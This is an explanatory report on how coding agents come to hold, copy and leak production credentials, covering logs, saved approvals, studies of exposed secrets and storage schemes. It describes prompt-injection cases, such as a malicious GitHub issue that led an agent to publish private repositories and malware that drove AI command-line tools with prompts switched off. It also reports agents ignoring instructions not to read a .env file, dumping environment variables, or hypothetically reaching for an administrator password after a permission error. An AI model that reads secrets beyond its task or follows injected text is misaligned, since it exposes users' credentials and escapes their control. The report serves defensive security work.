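# Production Secrets in the Hands of Coding Agents: Storage, Audit and Revocation

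## Credentials, custody and what an agent can reach

A coding agent is software in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to finish a task described in ordinary language. Much of that work involves services, such as code hosts and databases, that accept requests only from authorised callers. To use them, the agent needs a credential, which is any data that proves to a service that the caller may act. A production secret is a credential that works on live systems, meaning those that serve real users or hold real data or money.

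*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in an ordinary application only a secrets manager and a handful of trusted processes see a secret, whereas an agent adds a lasting conversation, outside documents, execution traces and messages to other agents. Any of these can end up with a copy. Custody means keeping a credential or a copy of it, and so being answerable for its storage, use and withdrawal, and with agents it can begin without anyone having decided on it.

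Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a column to the orders table in the shop's production PostgreSQL database by running a schema migration, a scripted change to the database's structure. The developer also wants a pull request on GitHub, which hosts the shop's code, so that colleagues can review and merge the script. The job requires two credentials: the password of a PostgreSQL account that is allowed to alter tables, and a token or key that GitHub accepts for pushing a branch and opening the pull request.

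### Kinds of credential

A password is the simplest credential. The migration program sends PostgreSQL an account name and a password, and it usually finds both in a connection string, a single line of text that also gives the server's address and the database's name. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to an account, and the calling program attaches it to every request. GitHub's personal access tokens work like this.

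OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the account's password. The program asks the owner for approval, exchanges the approval at an authorization server for an access token, and presents that token to the service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) includes a sample server reply containing an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token, which the program can use to get a new access token when the old one expires. A thief could use that access token for an hour at most, but may be able to use the refresh token to get new ones after that. *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools and data, therefore requires programs to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit.

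A cloud role is an identity inside a provider such as Amazon Web Services, with permissions attached. A machine running under the role can request temporary keys from an internal address called the metadata endpoint. Any process that can reach this address can get keys, even if no secret is stored in a file.

Access tokens and API keys are normally bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder needs no further proof of identity. A web request carries the token in a header line, after the word "Bearer". Before answering, the service checks that the token is valid and unexpired, and that its scope (the actions and resources it permits) covers the request. Nothing in the exchange ties the token to a person or a machine, so a copy in a log file works as well as the original. Jones and Hardt therefore advise against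 putting tokens in web addresses, which software often logs.

SSH keys, which many developers use to push code, do not quite fit the definition of a bearer secret, because the private key never crosses the network. GitHub stores the public key, and the developer's machine signs a challenge to prove that it has the private one. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent logins based on keys locked in hardware, nonetheless counts the SSH key among the bearer secrets that agents inherit from developers. That is fair for a key stored unencrypted in an ordinary file, because anyone who copies the file can sign from any machine.

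### The parts of a coding agent

The model only takes in text and produces text. The agent tool is the software around it that runs the model's commands, keeps its settings and logs, and connects it to services. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for the company's coding agent, describes a cycle in which the model outputs a request for an action, the tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then outputs the next request.

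Kenney and colleagues note that a model's weights can contain secrets memorised in training. A password that turns up during a task instead enters the context window, the text the model works from at each step. In Claude Code, that text includes the conversation so far, the contents of files and the output of commands. The shop's database password therefore enters the context window if the agent opens a settings file containing the connection string, or if the migration fails and prints the string in its error message. With a hosted model, the next request then sends the password to the vendor's servers.

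The agent tool has its own credentials, including the key used to access and pay for the model. These are often stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that developers can set these variables in the shell, the program that takes their typed commands, or in settings files, one of which is committed to source control with the project. Claude Code also saves every message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the developer's disk, so anything that enters the context window is stored there too.

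To run the migration, the tool starts a subprocess, a separate program that inherits its parent's environment variables unless something removes them. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's command-line coding agent, reports that these variables routinely contain API keys, cloud credentials and database connection strings. How often they do is one practitioner's judgement, but the inheritance is ordinary operating-system behaviour. It produces ambient credentials, which every process in an environment can use without being granted access for a particular task. At the shop, both the migration and the program that checks code formatting can read the production database password.

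An MCP server is a program that gives the agent ready-made actions, such as opening a pull request. Some run as local processes on the developer's machine and communicate with the agent tool through standard input and output. Under the MCP specification, these servers take their credentials from the environment, a rule already present in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision. Remote servers that use the specification's authorization scheme receive an OAuth access token with every request. In Model Context Protocol's architecture, a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. That limits what the agent tool sends to a server, but a local server running under the developer's account can still open the developer's files unless a sandbox prevents it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static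 keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

When the agent runs in the cloud, its commands execute in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the vendor's servers. The developer's keys stay on the laptop, so the sandbox needs another source of credentials. This is often a store that the vendor operates, in which case the vendor has custody too. A carelessly configured sandbox may also expose the cloud role of the machine it runs on.

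An agent's reach is the set of credentials that it or its subprocesses could read or use, whether or not anyone intended it to have them. The shop's job needs two credentials, but on a working developer's laptop the agent's reach may well include a cloud administrator's profile and a token for publishing packages.

### Holding, reading and causing use

To say that an agent "has" a password can mean several things. Whoever keeps the password or a copy of it holds it, and that is custody. A process can read the password if it can obtain the actual string of characters. A process can cause its use if it can bring about a request that the password authenticates, even if it never sees the string. The shop could arrange matters in any of these ways:

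| Arrangement | Who holds the secret | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent cause its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pastes the database password into the chat | Developer, agent tool and, with a hosted model, the vendor | Yes | Yes |
| The password sits in an environment variable on the laptop | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| An old session log contains a password that the shop has since changed | Agent tool | Yes, by opening the log | No |
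| A signing program keeps the SSH key out of the agent's sight | Developer | No | Yes |
| A deployment service runs migrations on request | Operator of the service | No | Yes |

Suppose the shop chooses the deployment service. The agent writes the migration script, asks the service to run it and gets back a line reporting success. For the pull request, the agent goes through a broker, a trusted process that adds the GitHub token to the outgoing request. The orders table now has its new column and the pull request is open, but the agent never held either credential and could not have read them. Kenney and colleagues demonstrated the GitHub half of this in September 2026. Code in a sandbox called GitHub and got the response a logged-in user would get, although it had supplied no token and a search of its environment variables found none. The test was small and used their own company's product,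 but one working case is enough to show that code can use a credential without holding it.

Withholding the secret does not remove every risk because, in their words, "an agent holding no secret can still invoke an authorized but destructive operation." If the agent's script drops a column instead of adding one, the deployment service logs in with the same password and PostgreSQL deletes the data. The agent tool may not be able to undo the action either. Anthropic notes that Claude Code can rewind its file edits but not its actions on remote systems, including databases.

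### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

If an agent can cause a secret to be used, anyone who can influence the agent may be able to do the same. One way to influence it is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction from the user. This can happen because the user's instructions and the material both reach the model as text in one context window. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker adds text to the user's own input, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in a web page or document for an agent to retrieve. Coding agents read many things in which an attacker could plant text, including bug reports and the source code of other people's packages.

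Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which someone filed a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue, went into the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. One token covered every repository the user could reach. The attacker did not need to see the token, because the agent used it on the attacker's behalf.

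The weakness is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to a file and gave the billing file's name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the bills. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them.

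Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler could refuse file names in its own directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were also sensitive, and new ones would appear. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user could then give the compiler only access that the user already had.

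Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that agents bring the problem back, because the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content gains the use of the user's authority. The parallel with Hardy's compiler is good but imperfect. The compiler ran its code exactly as written and the user only supplied a file name, whereas injected text can change which action the agent takes, which is harder to contain.

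If injection is a matter of borrowed authority, something outside the model has to check whose request the agent is serving, because the service receiving the call cannot. A better model would be a sufficient fix only if injection were just a defect of models. GitHub, for example, can authenticate the token and confirm that its scope permits the call, but it cannot determine whether the developer wanted the call made. Kenney and colleagues find no published defence that fully prevents injection, which for now is a strong reason to put the check outside the model.

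### Four ways a held secret gets misused

Injected instructions can cause a secret to be misused even if the agent can only trigger its use. If the agent can also read the secret, the attacker may be able to steal it. Ganesan reports a 2026 attack in which a crafted pull-request title took over several coding agents running in automated build systems, and the agents leaked the repositories' secrets through the code host. At the shop, a planted comment in a bug report might lead the agent to paste the connection string into its pull request.

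Malicious code on the same machine can reach credentials without using the model. A package's install script typically runs with the developer's permissions and can read whatever the developer can read. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, which Ganesan also describes, tainted versions of the Nx package stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The code also ran AI command-line tools it found on those machines to help with the search.

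An attacker who breaches a secret store can take secrets directly from whoever holds them, even when the agent isn't running. On 1 June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of Spaces, its application-hosting service, and advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues note that the platform treated the secrets as potentially exposed, and that the disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or abused every one. Still, a hosted platform keeps many customers' secrets in one place. An agent tool's log directory also becomes a secret store, on a smaller scale, once a password is written to it.

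An agent can misuse credentials without any attacker, through its own mistake or overreach. It might run the migration against production when the developer meant the test copy. Or, when the limited database account fails with a permission error, it might find an administrator's connection string in another file and try that. Ganesan's threat model doesn't cover such errors, since it consists of four adversaries: someone who plants text, malicious code on the host, an attacker on the network, and whoever controls a compromised cloud image. (The compromised image amounts to malicious code on the same machine, and the network attacker mostly depends on injected text having already misdirected the agent.) Kenney and colleagues do include ordinary model error among the events that can trigger misuse.

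### Three questions of custody

If a database password is in the developer's environment variables, every program started from that shell can read it, including any local MCP server. The session log also contains the password if a command has ever printed it.

An audit record is a stored entry of who used which credential, for what action, under whose authority and with what result. PostgreSQL can log that the migration account connected and altered the orders table, but the account name in that entry is the same whether the developer, the agent or a script inside a package opened the connection. Ganesan counts this missing attribution among the recurring failures in agent incidents.

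Revocation makes a credential stop working before it would have expired, and rotation replaces it with a new one and withdraws the old. If the shop changes the database password, every copy of the old one fails at the next login, including copies nobody knew about. But someone has to know there is a reason to change it. Suppose the agent tool saved the password in a session log, the log went to the vendor, and the vendor now announces a breach of its logs. The developer doesn't know the log contained a production password, so he or she assumes the notice is about chat transcripts and leaves the password alone. Undisclosed custody is therefore a security failure even before anyone misuses the copy, because the people able to revoke the secret do not know they should.

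## How secrets end up in an agent tool's files and logs

The shop's PostgreSQL password starts out in a `.env` file, a plain text file in the project folder that lists the program's settings. Many programs read their settings from environment variables, and *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) notes that a `.env` file is the most common way to supply those variables on a developer's own machine. One line of the shop's file is the connection string, which includes the password, and so far only the developer has a copy.

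### The path of one password

The agent needs the database's address to run the migration, so it opens the `.env` file. The agent tool returns the whole file to the model, which puts the password in the context window along with the address. Telling the agent not to read the file may not help. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* describes a developer whose project instructions told Claude not to read the `.env` file, and Claude read it anyway. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but such an instruction is only text in the context window, so nothing forces the model to comply.

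With a hosted model, the password goes to the provider in the tool's next request, and in every later one until the tool drops that part of the conversation. Some companies also route their staff's requests through a gateway, a server between the developer and the provider. *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, a post by Sonar, which sells secret scanning, warns that providers and gateways may both log prompts, and that gateways often do so in plain text. One file read can therefore leave copies with the agent tool, the model provider and the gateway's operator, even if there was no attack and the agent did roughly what the developer wanted.

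The password can reach the same parties even if the agent never opens the file. An agent tool captures what programs write to standard output, the text a person would see in the terminal, and passes it to the model. Suppose someone debugging the shop's migration script added a line that prints its settings, including the password, and never removed it. If the agent runs the script, the tool puts the password in the context window and sends it to the provider, whereas a person running it would only see the password on their screen.

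Claude Code has also written the password to disk by now, in its session transcript. Other tools do much the same. *Your AI coding agent has been writing* (2026), by the developer of a program that finds and removes secrets in these files, lists ten agents whose history files the program can scan, including Codex, Cursor and Copilot Chat. The developer concedes that deleting a secret from the local history does not affect what the provider has already received. Some tools also keep memory files, which are notes for later sessions. If the agent writes the connection string in one, the tool may load it into a new context window next week and send the password to the provider again for a task unrelated to the database.

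Sometimes a tool copies more than the model reads. Sonar cites press reports that a security researcher caught xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. The traffic contained an unaltered test password the researcher had planted in a `.env` file.

The last copy comes from a convenience feature. Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most shell commands, and one of the answers on offer is "Yes, and don't ask again". The tool then saves a rule to a file named `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. Suppose the agent, having read the password, writes it into the command that runs the migration, and the developer approves the command for good. The file might then contain something like this, adapted from an example in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*:

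```
"allow": [
  "Bash(npm test:*)",
  "Bash(PGPASSWORD=example-password psql -h db.internal -f add_column.sql)"
]
```

The entry for `npm test` is a pattern that covers a family of commands. The migration entry is the exact command, including the password, so the developer has unintentionally stored a credential while granting a permission.

A password in a command can end up in the settings file, whether the agent or the developer wrote the command. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, shows how a key typed in front of an ordinary command is saved there word for word. Christian's own file held 37 credentials, and Christian synchronised it between computers, so each computer had a copy. If the shop's developer commits such a file and pushes it to GitHub, everyone who can read the repository has a copy too.

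### Apiiro's study of saved approvals

Apiiro, an application security company, measured how often that happens in public repositories. It examined the files between 1 and 3 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), and published its results on 5 November. iTnews, which gives the fullest account, reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords. Others included 43 SSH logins for servers, some for the root account, which has full control of the server, and 23 keys for Amazon Web Services.

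Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations had also exposed secrets. One had published the owner password for the cloud database of a medical-records app. When Apiiro widened its count to include older versions of the file, a related settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts, the total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Menow's *Claude Code* points out that the two totals differ in scope and should not be added together.

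These settings files are meant to stay on the developer's machine. When Claude Code creates one, it adds the file to the developer's personal list of files that Git, the program that tracks changes to code, should ignore, but not to the project's list. According to Apiiro, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the personal list does not help if someone clones the project onto another machine, if a folder becomes a Git repository later, or if someone has already committed the file. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude was listed as a co-author of the commit that changed the file, though this does not show whether the model or the developer chose to include it.

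Secret scanners, which search code for apparent credentials, offered only partial protection. Apiiro ran two popular ones over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. So only 300 files were flagged by both, a poor overlap for tools that do the same job. According to Apiiro, as quoted by Cybernews, scanners look for known formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=` can be an ordinary word in an ordinary command. The shop's migration password is this kind of secret.

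Apiiro classified the 1,379 credentials by format and context without testing them, so some may no longer work and others may never have worked. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The study does not establish that anyone used the exposed secrets to break in. Its evidence for how the secrets get saved is quite strong, because Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two of Anthropic's current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model.

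Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets, that many good tools existed for that, and that his team was looking into prevention. iTnews reported that the team planned to prototype basic secret scanning. Cherny also recommended auto mode, which spares developers from maintaining lists of approved commands, but he agreed with a reader who objected that the same exposure could occur there. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025, more than a year before Apiiro published.

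Cherny also argued that because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file on creation, the exposed copies must have been ones that people created by hand and checked in. But a file that the tool wrote can still reach GitHub because of the gaps in the personal ignore list. Infobae reports that GitGuardian, another security company, examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is direct evidence against Cherny's claim. People could have copied such rules into new files, but that is an unlikely explanation for so many.

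GitGuardian's count, from 9 November, is much larger than Apiiro's. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of the credentials worked when it detected them. One reason for the gap is that Apiiro's main count covers files that were public in early November, while GitGuardian counted everything developers had pushed since January 2025, including what they later deleted. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian said that it did not know what had changed and that the question was one for Anthropic.

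The same settings file also leaks through package registries. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes monitoring npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file, and 33 of those files, roughly one in thirteen, held credentials. That rate is far above Apiiro's 1.1%, but the comparison is weak because the sample has only 428 files and the detection methods differ. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) notes that such secrets build up in places established security checks don't cover. It quotes Steve Giguere of Check Point, which owns Lakera, who points out that the credentials sit inside approved shell commands in an AI tool's local settings file.

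### Debug output in agent skills

The figures so far come from companies that sell security products, and reporters relayed most of them. There is peer-reviewed evidence for the printing route. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages that extend an agent with a plain-language description and, usually, scripts for it to run. A skill typically runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so it can read environment variables and configuration files.

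Chen and colleagues took a random 10% sample, 17,022 skills, from SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 skills that might leak a credential. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container holding fake credentials, each with a marker unique to the skill so they could trace any leak to its source. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted injection, such as a web page telling the agent to output its API key. A leak counted if it appeared in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the injection runs. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behaviour and judged 907 harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious.

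That leaves 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The careless ones contained 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were cases of information exposure, mostly through debugging lines that printed credentials. Those 1,007 cases make up 59% of all 1,708 issues when malicious skills are included. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access and refresh tokens. Once the tool had put that output into the context window, a request in plain English could retrieve the tokens, and the researchers confirmed the leak with an injection attack in their sandbox.

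Developers have long printed secrets while debugging, which is fairly harmless if the output stays on their screen. Chen and colleagues show that it becomes a leak when an agent tool captures the output. They found that fake credentials reached a place where they didn't belong, but they did not measure theft. Their sample came from one marketplace, and their code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret from one variable to another, so they may well have missed some leaks.

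They suggest that agent tools strip recognisable credentials from a program's output before the model receives it. This would catch a Google token with a standard prefix, but would be much less likely to catch the shop's database password, for the same reason that gitleaks and TruffleHog missed 215 files.

Chen and colleagues also found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages for 72% of the cases in which a developer had written a credential directly into a skill's code. They take this to suggest that coding assistants spread the bad habit, but they give no matching figure for skills without such credentials. People who publish skills for AI agents presumably use AI assistants heavily, so the rate could be just as high for those skills. If it is, the 72% figure is not evidence that assistants spread the habit.

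### MCP files and AI-assisted commits

Credentials also sit in the files that tell an agent tool which MCP servers to connect to. Hush Security, another vendor, searched public GitHub for these files and analysed about 82,000. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, 12% of the fields meant for a credential contained what appeared to be the credential itself, rather than a safer reference to an environment variable or a secrets manager. Of these hardcoded secrets, 55% had no format that a scanner could tie to a particular vendor, so Hush judged them by their name, length and randomness. Hush treats its figures as a lower bound because GitHub's search leaves out forks and caps the results of each query. However, it did not test whether the secrets worked, and the number of working credentials would be lower if some have since been revoked.

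GitGuardian's annual report covering 2025 counted 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, 14% of them were PostgreSQL connection strings. That would be more than 3,000 strings of the kind the shop keeps in its `.env` file.

SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that 3.2% of the public commits that Claude Code co-authored contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. The assistant may cause some of these leaks, but its users also differ from the average GitHub user. They may build more prototypes and connect more services, which means handling more keys, and their commits may be larger. Help Net Security's article says the doubled rate is not due to one assistant being uniquely careless, since people who code faster also create credentials faster. Isolating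 the assistant's effect would require comparing similar developers doing similar work with and without it.

The two rates also began to converge around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Crediting the new model would repeat the flaw in the first inference, because many things change in a month, including who uses the tool.

People often put secrets in these files themselves. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files and found that in more than eight out of ten cases a person had typed in the exposed key, usually to get something working. Agent tools read these files at the start of every session, so the key is loaded into the context window each time.

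Apiiro's 1.1% is a share of settings files, Chen and colleagues' 3.1% is a share of skills, Hush's 12% is a share of credential slots and GitGuardian's 3.2% is a share of commits, so the rates are not interchangeable. They also cover only what people published, which leaves out companies with private repositories, even those whose transcripts are full of passwords. I would put much more weight on the copying mechanisms, which Apiiro and Chen and colleagues both reproduced, than on any particular percentage.

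### One token needed, a whole file read

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from NordLayer, a security company with a product that monitors agents. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes to a project, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The assistant needed only that token, but the file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

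The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the tool sent the contents to an outside AI service. When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it printed all of the computer's environment variables instead of reporting that the token was missing. This exposed more passwords. The assistant then wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

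This is one vendor's account of one customer, so it doesn't show how common such episodes are. It does show why a tool that needs one credential may copy many others. Agents tend to read whole files, and developers tend to put all of a project's secrets in the same file. At the shop, an agent that opens `.env` for the database address may also pick up the key for the payment service. In NordLayer's case, nobody appears to have objected until the assistant itself raised the matter. By then, the provider had received the production passwords ten times.

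### The argument against undisclosed custody

The claim that keeping an undisclosed copy of a secret is a security failure, even if no attacker ever finds it, rests on a few premises, some better supported than others.

Copying a credential to a new place exposes it to every agent and process that can read that place. Suppose the shop's developer moves the database password from `.env` to a password manager. The session transcript still contains the password, and an agent that searches old transcripts for an unrelated error message can read it there. But a second copy in the same folder with the same permissions adds very little exposure until somebody moves or publishes the folder.

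An owner who does not know of a copy cannot protect it or withdraw it. The evidence that owners don't know is anecdotal, but it is striking because it comes from people who work in security. A security practitioner writing for ironPeak discovered that he had committed his own Claude Code settings file, which contained database passwords and API keys. In January 2026 the security company UpGuard published a study of 18,470 Claude configuration files from public repositories and remarked in passing that such files "do not contain credentials". If Apiiro's rate applied to that sample, about 200 of those files did contain credentials.

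A routine monthly change of the database password makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies that nobody knows about. But the owner cannot act on an unknown copy before then, for instance by keeping the transcript folder out of a backup or by responding to a breach at the model provider. A password that could have been revoked in minutes therefore stays valid until the next scheduled change, or indefinitely if there is no schedule.

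The tool's maker is the party able to disclose that a secret has been copied, because it wrote the code that saves approvals and transcripts and knows where they go and how long they stay. A developer can read the settings file, but must first suspect that it is worth opening, and would have to repeat the check for every tool and every update. The developer can't inspect the provider's logs at all. The maker doesn't have to recognize a secret to disclose the copy, and the scanners' results suggest that it often couldn't. The tool can display the exact rule it is about to save and name the file, leaving the developer to notice the password. However, the maker can't disclose copies it doesn't know about, such as those in a company's own gateway logs or in files that a third-party skill has written.

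The tool's maker can disclose this, and I think it should. Cherny's first response, that good tools for removing secrets already exist, puts much of the responsibility on the developer. Radware's finding that people typed in most of the exposed keys themselves gives that view some support, but I don't think it is enough. A developer who puts a password in a command takes a risk with that command. However, the maker decided for every user that the tool would keep the command in a project file, and it can explain that decision to all of them with little effort. This is a judgement about responsibility rather than a finding, and someone who thinks developers should audit their own tools will weigh it differently.

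Menow reports that Anthropic's documentation does say that lasting approvals can go into `settings.local.json`, so "undisclosed" is a little harsh as a description of the file. But whoever has to decide whether to replace a credential needs to know about that specific credential, and a developer can't learn from a general page about settings that the command on the screen contains a password and that one click will store it.

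### The objection from the developer's shell

A sceptic could object that an agent with the same access as the developer adds no meaningful exposure. The developer's shell already has the production password in an environment variable, the `.env` file has it in plain text, and many shells record typed commands in a history file. Malicious code that can read Claude Code's transcript can usually read these too.

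An attacker who is already on a developer's laptop mostly doesn't need an agent's transcripts to find secrets. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in September 2025, found them by running TruffleHog over its victims' files. After a second wave late in 2025, GitGuardian identified 33,185 distinct secrets from the compromised machines, and SC Media reports that about 5% of the machines held more than 100. No change to Claude Code will protect a developer who already has a hundred secrets in plain text. Agents can still make things somewhat worse. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* argues that their growing access to files, terminals and credential stores makes the laptop a more valuable target.

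The objection fails for copies that leave the laptop, because a shell doesn't send its environment variables to a model provider. In NordLayer's case, the passwords were already on the engineer's computer, but the assistant sent passwords to an outside company ten times. Where a copy is stored on the laptop also matters. A shell's history file is normally in the developer's home directory, outside any project, so an ordinary commit doesn't include it. Claude Code saves its approvals in a file inside the project folder, which developers routinely publish. GitHub has over 100,000 copies of that file, which suggests that the difference matters in practice.

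Copies of a secret also differ in how long they last. An environment variable that the developer sets by hand disappears when the terminal closes, but if a command printed its value, the transcript keeps it. *Your AI coding agent has been writing* claims that people clean their shell history while their agent history only grows. That is surely not true of every developer or tool, but a "don't ask again" approval is permanent by design.

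Finally, the objection about reach doesn't address the premise about the owner's knowledge. The shop's developer put the password into `.env` and will remember to look there if the database account is ever in danger. They may also know that shells keep a history, since shells have done so for decades. Few developers would think to check a list of approved commands, and none can check the provider's logs.

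## Storing the secret

The shop's developer could move the database password out of `.env` to somewhere safer. The options range from a file that only the developer's account can open to a key that never leaves a chip. They differ mainly in who can get the plaintext (the secret in usable form) rather than the ciphertext (its encrypted form).

| Scheme | What is written, and where | Who can get the plaintext | Misuse it can stop |
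|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext file with restricted permissions | The secret itself, on the developer's disk | Any process running as the developer | None of the four; it only keeps out other accounts on the machine |
| Operating system's keychain | An encrypted entry in the system's own store | Programs on the entry's access list | Malicious code on the machine, if the list is short |
| Encrypted file | Ciphertext in the project, with the key kept elsewhere | Anyone who can read the key | A breach that yields the file without the key |
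| Central secrets manager | Ciphertext on a server, with a master key in a separate service | The server, on behalf of callers it recognises | A breach that yields only the database or a backup |
| Secure hardware | A private key inside a chip | Nobody; the chip only signs | Theft of the key by malicious code or from a store |

None of these schemes stops an agent from misusing a secret it is allowed to use, whether by mistake or because of injected instructions. Storage mostly affects how much an intruder can steal.

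### A file that only its owner can read

On Linux and macOS, every file has a mode, a short number that sets who may read, change or run it. Mode 0600 lets the owner read and change the file and gives other accounts no access. The password in the file is still unencrypted. Mode 0600 helps on a server that several people share, but very little on a personal laptop. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of teaching slides, points out that the agent and every other process running as the same user can still read the file.

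The mode may also be looser than the developer expects. Netwrix, a security company that compared 14 AI tools in May 2026, found that Claude Code's credential file has mode 0600 on Linux. But when Linux runs inside Windows and the file is stored in the Windows file system, it can inherit mode 0777, which lets every account read and change it.

The s1ngularity attack shows that a file mode does little against malicious code. On 26 August 2025 someone published tainted versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about four million downloads a week. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, the install script ran on macOS and Linux immediately after installation and searched for `.env` files, SSH keys, cloud settings and tokens. It also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and ran any it found with permission prompts switched off, telling them to list files likely to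 contain secrets. The instructions told the agents not to use administrator rights. Using them might have produced a suspicious password prompt, and the attack could open the files without them.

The script published what it found in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on the laptop. More than 1,100 of the 2,349 stolen credentials still worked when GitGuardian analysed them. The credentials came from 1,079 sources, which Docker describes as repositories and Ganesan as developer machines, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

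Docker's remedy is to run the agent in a virtual machine that contains the project folder but not the developer's home directory. The s1ngularity search would then miss the SSH keys and cloud settings, but it would still find the shop's database password, because `.env` is in the project folder.

### The operating system's keychain

A keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system manages, such as Keychain on macOS or Credential Manager on Windows. Someone who copies the files from a stolen disk gets only ciphertext. On macOS, each entry has an access list of programs that may read it without further permission. If the shop's entry lists only the migration program, macOS prompts the developer for a password before any other program can read the secret.

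A long or careless access list removes most of that protection. *Skipping the lock*, from the identity security vendor Silverfort, reports that Claude Code's keychain entry on macOS trusted a general-purpose Apple utility instead of Claude Code itself. Any program can run that utility, so any process under the developer's account could silently read the login and the tokens for connected MCP servers. Silverfort confirmed this on version 2.1.185. Anthropic's Claude Desktop protects its tokens better on macOS. It keeps an encryption key in the keychain, allows only its own signed program to read the key, and stores the encrypted tokens in a file.

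Anthropic closed Silverfort's report of 25 June 2026 within 19 minutes, because the company fully trusts processes that run as the same user. It later told Silverfort that it was tracking a tighter access list as a hardening improvement. Anthropic has a point that an approval prompt may not stop malware that stays on a laptop, since the malware could alter the tool and wait for the developer to approve a request. But the prompt seems worth having. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* notes that it would stop malware that runs once and grabs what it can, as the s1ngularity install script did.

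Silverfort adds that security software can already detect an unexpected process opening a credentials file, but that reading a keychain entry produces no file event. A keychain entry with a permissive access list can therefore be harder to monitor than a plain file and almost as easy to steal.

Even when only a few programs are allowed to read a secret, one of them may pass it on. The GitHub command-line program has a command that returns its stored token, and NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* notes that the command works the same whether the token is in a keychain or a file. Malware running under the developer's account could run that command to get the token.

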